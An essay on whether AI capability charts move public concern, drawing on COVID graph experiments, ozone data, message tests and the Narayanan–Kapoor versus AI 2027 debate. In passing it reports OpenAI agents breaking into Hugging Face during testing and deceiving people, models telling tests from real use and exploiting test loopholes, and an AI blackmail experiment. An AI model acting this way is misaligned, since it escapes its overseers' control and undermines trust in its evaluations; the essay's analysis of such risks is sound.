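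The other two studies tried to correct it. In one, half the participants first read three sentences explaining that cases were doubling every three days and that many people wrongly assume a steady pace. In the other, everyone knew the doubling time and predicted the total number of cases 15 days ahead, but half of them made four intermediate guesses first. That half's final predictions were 173% higher than those of people who guessed in one go. Both corrections also raised support for social distancing, though the evidence for this is only moderately strong (p = 0.019 and p = 0.024).

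These studies are the best evidence that understanding a curve can change what people want done about it. But people in March 2020 already knew that more infections meant more illness. Lammers and colleagues suspect that the correction worked, where earlier ones had failed, because the threat was so personal and prominent in the news.

How a chart-maker states the growth also matters. *Intuition and exponential growth* describes an experiment in which one group learned a disease's daily growth rate and the other its doubling time, with just over 100 people in each group. The correct answers fit an outbreak that starts with 974 cases and spreads for 30 days.

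| Question | Correct answer | Median guess, growth rate given | Median guess, doubling time given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with slow spread (9% a day, or doubling in 8 days) | 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Cases with fast spread (26% a day, or doubling in 3 days) | 1 million | 15,000 | 256,000 |
| Cases prevented by cutting fast spread to slow spread | 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 |

Describing AI progress in doubling times, as METR does, is therefore probably the clearer choice, but two-thirds of the people who were given the doubling time still misjudged the fast spread. They did worst on the last row, where the median guess underestimated the benefit of slowing down by more than 90%. If people reason about AI in the same way, they will undervalue a slowdown even when they accept the trend.

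*Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* reports that people judge exponential growth more accurately when it is presented as a falling series, whether in numbers or graphs. A few AI trends do fall, such as the price of a given level of performance, but a falling price looks like good news rather than a sign of risk.

### What the axis changes

During the pandemic many newspapers drew deaths on a logarithmic axis, as makers of AI charts often do with compute and task lengths. Romano, Sotis and colleagues showed 2,074 US residents the same graph of American deaths, half of them on a linear axis and half on a logarithmic one, in *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* (2020). When asked in which of two periods of about a week deaths had risen more, 84% of the linear group and 41% of the logarithmic group answered correctly.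 The gap was wider on a similar question about an invented disease, for which the published regression implies that about 92% and 10%, respectively, answered correctly.

Guessing between the two periods would give the right answer half the time, so most people in the logarithmic group had misread the graph, not merely failed to understand it. When growth slows, a logarithmic line flattens even while the number of deaths per week is still rising, and a reader who mistakes the axis for a linear one thinks things are improving. The two groups were about equally confident in their answers, according to the researchers' summary for a general audience, *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19*.

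Readers sometimes overestimated growth. When asked to predict total deaths a week ahead, the group shown a logarithmic graph gave an average of 71,250 and the group shown a linear graph gave 63,429. The actual total was 54,256.

Other experiments support using a logarithmic axis. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* reports that people predicted the course of a fast-growing epidemic better on a logarithmic graph, and that changing the axis range didn't mislead them. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots. The participants extended straight lines accurately but consistently underestimated noisy exponential curves.

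The findings are consistent if the best axis depends on the question. Readers can extend a trend with a ruler on a logarithmic chart, but they need a linear chart to compare the size of two increases. A commenter on the general-audience summary similarly objected that the questions were all about change over a single week, which linear graphs show well.

It is much less clear whether the axis changes what people want. People who saw the linear graph were slightly more worried about the health crisis, but the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.081). The groups didn't detectably differ on any of the four policy questions, which were about closing businesses, reopening them, wearing masks and paying a tax for masks. Differences appeared only after Romano and colleagues adjusted for people's other answers, including how well they understood the graph. The graph had already affected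 some of those answers, so adjusting for them can create differences that aren't real.

Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues surveyed 2,500 Canadians in early April 2020 for *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens' Support*. One group saw a linear graph, one a logarithmic graph and one no graph. All three groups supported confinement about equally and expected it to last about as long. More than half of the sample rated their support 10 out of 10, which left little room for any graph to raise it. Respondents may also have already seen so many such graphs that one more made no difference. Most people haven't seen many AI graphs, so an AI version of the experiment might find a larger effect.

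### Lakes that freeze and lakes that don't

A gradual line may leave people unmoved even when they read it correctly. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, tested an alternative by showing some participants a graph of a town's winter temperatures and others a yes-or-no record of whether the town's lake had frozen each winter. The researchers generated the two data sets with equally strong trends, as they explain in *Informing the Boiling Frog*.

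People who saw the lake data thought climate change had affected the town more than people who saw the temperature data did. Across experiments with 799 people, the difference was 0.40 standard deviations (95% interval 0.26 to 0.54), so the typical person in the lake group gave a higher rating than about 66% of the temperature group. The result was similar with real lake records.

The lake group also thought the temperature had changed more than the other group thought it had, although the lake group hadn't seen the temperatures. The researchers attribute the effect partly to an illusion of sudden change, so people became more concerned but less accurate. The cut-off that defines the ozone hole has a similar effect. On AI charts, the nearest equivalent is the moment when a model passes the human score. Those moments soon lose their effect, whereas people notice for themselves when they can't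 skate on a lake.

### Which AI messages move people

Campaigners who want stricter AI rules have tested which arguments work. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. The team came from the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk (the risk that AI wipes out or permanently disempowers humanity).

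Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four of the messages at random, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. Each message came up about three times per person, and forcing a choice stops people from rating everything highly. Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by those about children, and the three messages about children did well most consistently. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second-last in most demographic groups, but fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds.

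This method ranks messages against each other, so it can't show whether the top message would move anyone to act or whether the bottom one put anyone off. The ranking also depends on which messages are tested. In the same month, Travis M. surveyed 403 Americans for *What concerns people about AI?*, a study for the website Clearer Thinking, and asked them to rate their concern about 16 issues. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control came top, and none of them was among Seismic's six themes. Job losses came fourth.

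Seismic has a mixed interest in the result. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes it as a group of marketing veterans who now focus on AI safety. Many people in the AI safety movement would rather talk about extinction, which makes the low score for extinction more believable. But Seismic had already concluded from its own polling in June 2025 that everyday worries were the way to reach people, and it presents the message test as confirmation.

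*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a more informal test by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The researchers, who call the test "small and scrappy", ran it because they were curious about the arguments on their own website. They asked roughly 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main poll, how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or severe disempowerment. Each person then read one of eleven arguments and answered again.

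In the main poll, 20% of people raised their estimate of AI risk, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points. One of the eleven arguments was a decoy that claimed to be about threats to humanity but only argued that AI might contribute a lot to music, and people rated it the third most compelling. The argument from expert opinion, which campaigners often use, was the least effective at raising estimates. In an earlier round, when the researchers printed counterarguments under each argument, three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them.

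A longer encounter seems to shift views more. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, polled the audience at a Harvard talk that Soares gave about his book on AI and extinction, with Kestin as moderator. The talk, conversation and questions lasted about an hour. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%. Most of that jump comes from the wide answer bands, since the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9% and 61% of people didn't change their answer. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered it and none raised it.

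The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and the poll had no comparison group. Some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although the poll was anonymous. The result suggests that newcomers can change their minds about extinction risk in an evening, but it's weak evidence about people who wouldn't attend such a talk.

### A real incident in the script

The most recent evidence comes from *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) by Engagious, a research firm. It covers focus groups held on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they feel from moment to moment as they listen to a script. The summary doesn't identify who paid for the work, but the tests were clearly meant to find a persuasive case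 for regulation.

In July the script asked people to take catastrophic risks seriously because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the three executives with a plain account of the Hugging Face attack, and it reports a "sizable persuasive effect". Risks that people had treated as conjecture in July now seemed real to them, and they began to mention films such as *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

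The script that worked best with all four kinds of participant moved from familiar worries to unfamiliar ones:

1. It began with present problems, namely jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy.
2. It told the story of the Hugging Face attack, including the agents' deception.
3. It turned to future dangers, such as people using AI to cause catastrophe or gain control over others, and AI threatening humans by itself.
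4. It ended with particular policies. These were government testing of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents, a way to switch AI off in a crisis, tighter export controls on chips, freedom for states to pass their own laws, and more say for citizens over data centres.

The August script also acknowledged that the danger sounds like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had tested poorly, with the claim that AI is dehumanising. Engagious compared sessions held weeks apart, not randomly assigned groups, and gives no participant numbers or dial scores. The attack may well have made the difference, but the tests can't isolate or measure its effect.

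The participants' reactions still fit Seismic's explanation of why extinction messages fail. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people struggle with dangers that have no precedent in their own experience. They say *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, succeeded because viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the bombing of cities. The Hugging Face attack gave the argument about AI risk a modest precedent.

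Most of the August participants hadn't heard of the attack, although OpenAI had announced its part in it more than three weeks earlier. So an incident can dominate the technology press without most of the public hearing about it.

Participants in the July sessions supported the six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. To win support for incident reports or testing, campaigners may therefore not need to convince people that a capability curve leads to disaster. Conservatives liked particular measures much better than "more regulation", and some liberals doubted that the government could enforce anything.

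Some groups now spend heavily to reach people who don't follow the subject. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British campaign group, drew a total of just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one video it paid another creator to make drew 1.6 million. A different creator's video about an AI experiment did poorly until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", after which it reached 10 million views. Deadly stories evidently attract clicks, even though extinction ranks last in message tests. Some of the sponsored videos are about how fast AI is improving, but view counts don't show whether viewers understood the trend or worried more afterwards.

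### Polls before and after the charts

Americans were worried about AI before the best-known capability chart existed. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reviews earlier surveys and finds that concern consistently outweighs excitement and that most people favour regulation. In a nationally representative survey from 2023, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, 2025) found broad support for measures ranging from slowing AI development to outright bans. Support was higher among people who saw more risk in AI or trusted the government more, and lower among those who trusted AI companies.

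In July 2023 the polling company YouGov asked 1,001 American voters whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and Kestin and Soares report that 70% agreed. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, commissioned the poll, and people readily agree with statements that commit them to nothing. The poll came 20 months before METR published its task-length chart, so the chart can't have created this majority. More likely causes are ChatGPT, the news coverage that followed it, and the warnings AI company leaders gave in May 2023.

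In June 2025, three months after the METR chart appeared, Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment among their problems. When asked about particular effects, 60% worried about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs.

According to Trippenbach and colleagues, online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the open letters and summits of 2023 and rose only in late August 2025, when newspapers covered the suicides of young people who had confided in chatbots. Search indexes usually show each month relative to the peak, so "near zero" may only mean much lower than in that August. The timing still suggests that interest rose because of a harm parents could imagine, not because of a graph.

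These polls are hard to read as a trend because they surveyed three very different groups. In 2023, 70% of American voters agreed with the statement. In 2024, about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with it, and in March 2026, so did 93% of those polled before the Harvard talk began.

Repeated polls are better evidence. The Decoder reported a rise in the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good, and this looks like a real change. But such polls can't show which event caused it, because new charts, launches, layoffs, lawsuits and hacking incidents have often come within weeks of one another over the past two years.

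The effect of any one chart would also be too small to see in polls. If one person in ten saw a chart and became 10 percentage points more likely to be concerned, the national figure would rise by one point. Two polls of 1,000 people each can differ by about four points through chance alone, and each poll would need roughly 39,000 people to detect a one-point rise reliably. Asking people whether they had seen the chart wouldn't solve the problem, because those who had seen it were probably more interested in AI to begin with.

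It is just as hard to tell what people expect from AI. In the AI Impacts survey, the public's mean estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 24% and the median was 11%. AI researchers had given a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5% to a similar question in 2023. The public's estimates were much lower when people chose a range by pressing a button instead of typing a number. The experiments on growth suggest that laypeople would expect slower progress than the charts imply. Kestin and Soares note that forecasters have also underestimated progress, since AI reached winning standard at the Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade earlier than they had predicted in 2021.

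### An experiment still to run

No published experiment seems to have shown people an AI capability graph and measured whether they became more concerned. Researchers could test this fairly easily by randomly assigning people to six groups, each of which would see one of three charts, either alone or followed by a short account of a real incident. Two charts would show AI task lengths, one on a logarithmic axis and one on a linear axis. The third would show something unrelated that grows just as fast, to separate the effect of AI progress from the effect of any steep line. AI Impacts' decoy about music shows why this control is necessary.

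Participants would first say how concerned they were and which policies they supported. Next, they would be asked what a point on the chart meant and where the line would be in a year, since asking this earlier might make them study the chart harder than they would in a newspaper. The researchers would also offer them the chance to send a message to their representative, to test whether concern led to action, and survey them again a month later to see whether the concern lasted.

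The experiment would have to be large. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups requires about 15.7 / *d*² people per group. Detecting an effect of 0.40, as large as that of the lake data, takes about 100 per group. A single chart would probably have a smaller effect, and detecting one of 0.15 takes about 700. Testing whether the chart works better when an incident accompanies it would take about 1,400 per group, or 8,400 people in all. Several of the polls already described had more than 2,000 respondents, so the cost isn't prohibitive.

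If people read the AI chart correctly and raised their forecasts but didn't become more concerned, better axes and captions wouldn't help much. If only the groups that also read about an incident became more concerned, the chart would be useful mainly as support for a story about harm, as Engagious' results hint. If the chart alone raised concern as much as the incident did, campaigners would have been right to put so much effort into spreading it.

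## Why a rising capability curve does not show harm

An experiment could show whether capability charts worry people, but not whether that worry is justified. Someone who reads the axis correctly still has to work out how the trend could lead to harm. The table compares how far the ozone record and the main AI charts are from measuring harm.

| Chart | What it measures | Open or closed data | Main audience | Steps between the line and damage |
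|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic ozone | Thickness of the ozone layer each spring | Open, with ground and satellite readings to compare | Newspaper readers and governments | More UV-B reaches people, and more of them fall ill |
| Training compute | Operations in a model's final training run | Mostly outside estimates, some based on leaks | Forecasters, investors and lawmakers | Compute turns into ability, the ability works in the real world, somebody misuses it or it fails, and defences don't hold |
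| Benchmark scores | Best AI score against a human score | Public scores, poorly documented human baselines | General news readers | Test skill carries over to real work, then misuse or failure, then weak defences |
| Task length | Human working time of tasks that a model completes half the time | Public results, some private tasks | AI researchers, investors and the technology press | Skill at tidy software tasks carries over to messy ones, then misuse or failure, then weak defences |
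| Company research charts | Pace of a company's progress and AI's share of its research | Closed, apart from what the company releases | AI safety specialists and forecasters | Faster research produces dangerous abilities, then misuse or loss of control, then weak defences |
| Launch charts | A new model's scores against its rivals' | The company chooses what to publish | Customers, investors and journalists | The advertised skill is real, then misuse or failure, then weak defences |
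| AISI's cyber tests | Length of hacking tasks that a model completes | Public summaries | Governments and security officials | The skill works on defended networks, then somebody attacks, then defences fail |

No AI capability chart shows the last two steps that lead to harm, in which a person or an AI agent does something harmful and nothing stops it. Ozone loss can cause harm without these steps, because sunlight arrives whether or not anyone acts. Tests of dangerous abilities measure something closer to harm than the other charts do, but they don't cover these two steps either.

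### A line that most people want to rise

Many people benefit from AI that writes better software or answers harder medical questions, whereas nobody benefits from a thinner ozone layer. A rising capability curve therefore looks like good news to anyone who expects to use the AI.

In the ozone case, the closest counterpart to a capability curve is a chart of CFC sales. CFCs were useful as nontoxic, nonflammable refrigerants, and a manufacturer in the 1960s would have been pleased to see sales rise. Scientists later measured the damage on a separate graph that tracked only ozone loss. AI has only rough equivalents of that second graph, such as incident counts, so people look for both benefit and danger in the capability curve.

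*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from more than 100 experts, points out that systems that write working code also help people write malware. *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, takes the argument further. An attacker who wants to trick an employee into giving up a password might ask a model to collect facts from social media profiles and then to write a friendly, persuasive email. A marketing department could make the same two requests. The harm comes from how the attacker combines the steps, which the model can't see. A chart of how well models write emails would look the same whether attackers or marketers were using them.

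Narayanan told Yascha Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), that many technology and business leaders predict upheaval just because the numbers on "AI capability charts" are going up. Some predict the end of human labour or money, and others a threat to humanity's existence. He thinks these are valid worries, but that many bottlenecks stand between capability and its effects, good or bad. Investors who infer future profit from the curve and campaigners who infer future catastrophe both overlook these bottlenecks.

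### No agreed function from ability to damage

The panel that advised the ozone treaty's members could estimate how much skin cancer each 1% of lost ozone would cause, but nobody can say how much damage another doubling in the length of tasks AI can complete would cause.

Narayanan and Kapoor explain why estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe are hard to justify. A sound estimate can come from a record of similar past events, as in car insurance, or from an exact model, as in poker. The ozone panel had some of both, because doctors had studied people who lived with different amounts of sunlight and physicists knew how ozone absorbs UV-B. Forecasters have neither for an AI catastrophe, so they rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. The argument is weaker for everyday harms such as fraud, which happen often enough to count.

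Even performance on tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". The tests often seem to overstate usefulness because they leave out the complications of real work. The OECD's *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* describes an emerging consensus that the gap needs closing quickly.

Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool built by the hospital software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate in Epic's own checks, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting diagnoses that doctors had already made. A chart of Epic's internal scores would have looked excellent.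 Patients were in danger because the tool was much worse than its scores, and fear of powerful AI would not have led anyone to expect that.

The gap can also hide danger. According to Bengio and colleagues, models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so developers could release a model without noticing what it can do. The same score might therefore overstate a model's usefulness and understate its risk.

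For some abilities, it isn't clear whether more capability means more damage or less. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor discuss fuzzers, programs that bombard software with odd inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone could download them, but they became a core tool of defenders, who have better access to the systems they are testing. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that such transitions can be painful, since 15-year-olds could briefly bring down major shopping sites. Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI.

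### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Researchers who study natural disasters usually divide risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Exposure is how many people or things are in the hazard's path, and vulnerability is how badly it would harm them. An earthquake of the same strength might kill nobody in a desert and thousands in a city of brick houses, but a chart of earthquake strength would show the same value for both.

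The risk from ozone loss also depended on exposure and vulnerability. Few people lived under the hole, and hats and sunglasses would have reduced vulnerability without reducing the hazard. But the number of people under a given patch of sky, and how easily their skin burned, changed little from year to year. Most of any change in risk over a few years therefore came from the ozone itself, so a reader could treat the ozone graph as a fair guide to that change.

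With AI, exposure and vulnerability can change as fast as capability. Exposure depends on how many people and organisations use AI, or deal with others who do, and on how much they entrust to it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Vulnerability depends on how quickly companies fix flaws in their software, whether suppliers of genetic material check who is ordering it, and whether a hospital can keep working when its computers are down.

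Unlike UV-B radiation, criminals look for the weakest target and change methods when defences improve. Average protection therefore matters less than the protection of whoever is worst defended. Multiplying a hazard score by exposure and vulnerability scores would also be a mistake, because attackers respond to all three.

### How much is too much

The ozone layer had a normal thickness, so scientists could measure both its loss and its recovery. AI capability has no earlier level that people would generally want to return to. The line for human performance on a benchmark chart is only a point of comparison, not a limit. Pocket calculators passed the human level at arithmetic decades ago without any obvious harm. Legal compute thresholds only mark where closer scrutiny begins. *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their essays, summarizes one from May 2025 as claiming that no capability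 threshold will lead to sudden impacts.

A limit set by convention can be useful. The cut-off for the ozone hole is also a convention, but it applies to one substance with a known effect on health. A similar line for AI would have to apply to one ability and one danger, such as skill at making viruses, because a general index covers too many different things.

### One year of doubling

Suppose a model can complete 5-hour software tasks half the time, and that this task length doubles every four months, reaching 40 hours after a year. METR's formula, with the slope implied by its first figures for GPT-5, gives the model's chance of completing tasks of other lengths.

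| Time the task takes a person | Success at the start | Success a year later | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 79% | 95% | 1.2-fold |
| 40 hours | 16% | 50% | 3.2-fold |
| 1,000 hours | 1.4% | 6.9% | 5-fold |

The time horizon has grown eightfold, but the chance of completing any particular task has grown by less, and for short tasks it has hardly changed. To estimate how much more damage to expect from hacking, for example, somebody would also need to know:

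- how closely success on METR's tidy tasks matches success at real break-ins
- how long a typical break-in takes a skilled person
- how many people want to carry one out, and how often AI agents try without being asked
- how many of those people can get a capable model, given its price and its safeguards
- how many times each of them tries
- how many attempts the defenders stop
- how many people depend on each system that the attackers reach
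- how much each victim loses, and how long repairs take
- how many of the attacks would have succeeded without AI
- how many other attacks defenders prevent with the same model.

Repeated attempts can matter more than a better model. With a 16% chance of success per attempt, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once 82% of the time if the attempts were independent. They wouldn't be fully independent, because models tend to succeed every time on some tasks and never on others.

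The same capability chart is compatible with damage rising sharply or falling slightly. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 attackers each attempt a 40-hour break-in once a year, defenders stop 90% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, and each success causes $100,000 in damage. Expected damage starts at about $1.6 million a year. If only the model's ability changes, damage rises to $5 million. If the number of attackers also quadruples, it rises to $20 million. If the number of attackers stays the same and defenders use the new models to stop 97% of those attacks, damage falls slightly from its starting level, to $1.5 million. Estimating harm from accidents would require a separate calculation, starting with how much work people hand over to AI and how often it fails without anyone noticing.

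### When crossing a threshold is the warning

For some dangers, most of that list hardly matters, because capability is the only thing missing. Suppose a few dozen people in the world want to start a pandemic and have money and a laboratory, but lack the skill. The risk from them is close to zero until a model can supply the skill, and then it jumps, although nothing else has changed. A test showing that a model has reached that level is therefore a warning in itself, and no harm would be visible before the pandemic.

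The delegates who negotiated the Montreal Protocol on ozone could act before anyone had detected more UV-B at the ground because they had a chemical theory of how the damage would happen. Astronomers can also warn of asteroid impacts before any damage. In early 2025 they gave an asteroid called YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements then brought the chance close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor use this case to explain speculative risks, which further evidence might show to be zero. They put catastrophe from an AI that acts against its makers' intentions in this category. But the asteroid case also shows that people can take a warning seriously before any damage if they agree on how the damage would come about.

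AI companies have already acted on threshold reasoning. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial later made it somewhat less likely that novices lacked only knowledge, but the companies had to decide before its results were available.

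Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to harm, but those who act too soon may entrench measures that don't work.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep growing, but they separate capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They propose limiting the power that capable systems get, for example by restricting their access rights, monitoring them and building in automatic shutdowns. They also expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, as electricity did. Factories took nearly 40 years to gain much from electricity because owners had to redesign the whole building around it.

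The slow adoption of AI by organisations offers little protection against deliberate attacks because, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in their May 2026 essay, attackers don't have to wait for it. Their argument about misuse therefore depends on the balance between attack and defence, and on other obstacles. A biological attack takes materials, specialised equipment and practical know-how, and governments can put checks on all of these without restricting AI. Their argument implies that more capable AI may not be enough for an attacker to succeed. They add that restricting the most advanced models delays misuse by a few months at most, because models that anyone can download soon catch up.

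Even a few months could be valuable to defenders, and the same essay grants that testing models before release could give them more time to prepare if governments and companies do it well. So the two sides are closer on how to use a dangerous-capability test than on how frightening the general curves are. They disagree more sharply about restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor object to limiting what companies can release because of harms nobody has demonstrated, especially when governments bypass the normal lawmaking process.

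The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is awkward for their view. In AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter they named after the essay, they had written that risks are realised when AI is deployed, not when it is developed, but OpenAI's agents broke in while being tested. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published in the newsletter that September, replies that known methods of control would have prevented the break-in. It adds that companies will be able to control more capable agents only if they invest enough in doing so, which makes rising capability a reason to spend more on security even before anything goes wrong.

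### What each side would accept as evidence

Both sides expected the curves to rise. In November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and several of the *AI 2027* forecasters published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system would outscore the best humans on all the benchmarks that leading developers then reported, and that AI could beat even ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra's scores are therefore compatible with both positions, and a steeper benchmark curve can't settle the disagreement.

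The *AI 2027* forecasters see some tests, including the HCAST tasks that METR uses, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. But Narayanan and Kapoor think a model could beat people at every problem in a coding test and still be unable to replace them as software engineers. Everyone who signed the statement agreed that AI might still be unable to book a flight reliably on an ordinary website at the end of 2029.

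Narayanan and Kapoor say their view would be wrong, or no longer useful, if somebody develops and deploys "strong AGI" within a decade. Asterisk defines this as AI that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well as the best of them, but faster and more cheaply. They also think they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems begin to improve themselves. Their original essay also predicts, more narrowly, that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. By their reasoning, a chatbot that raised money for charity wouldn't disprove the prediction about persuasion, because people often give willingly.

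The *AI 2027* forecasters have also made a testable prediction. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, ending in systems so capable that the limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe no longer matter. A decade without such a loop would be strong evidence against this view. The forecasters also revise their dates as evidence arrives. Between April and November 2025, three of them moved their median dates for strong AGI two to four years later, although Daniel Kokotajlo has since said he expects an intelligence explosion in 2027.

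Researchers can test the claims about particular dangers without waiting a decade. A larger version of the laboratory trial, with current models, would give direct evidence on whether knowledge is the missing condition for a biological attack. If novices with AI did several times better, the threshold argument would be much stronger. Continued failure at the practical steps would instead strengthen the case for guarding materials and equipment. For hacking, the useful comparison is between scores on AISI's ranges and the number of successful attacks on well-defended organisations, but the data for it barely exist. Narayanan and Kapoor complain of "a striking dearth of knowledge" about how attackers use AI.

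The signatories of the Asterisk statement want AI companies to be open about their safety measures, accept outside audits, and quickly tell the public about new capability trends and safety incidents. They also said they were working together on measures to tell their two futures apart in advance. Separately, Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a system for testing AI agents, into an early warning system that would identify when agents cross capability thresholds for major real-world effects in particular fields. AI as Normal Technology describes these thresholds as necessary but not always sufficient for such effects.
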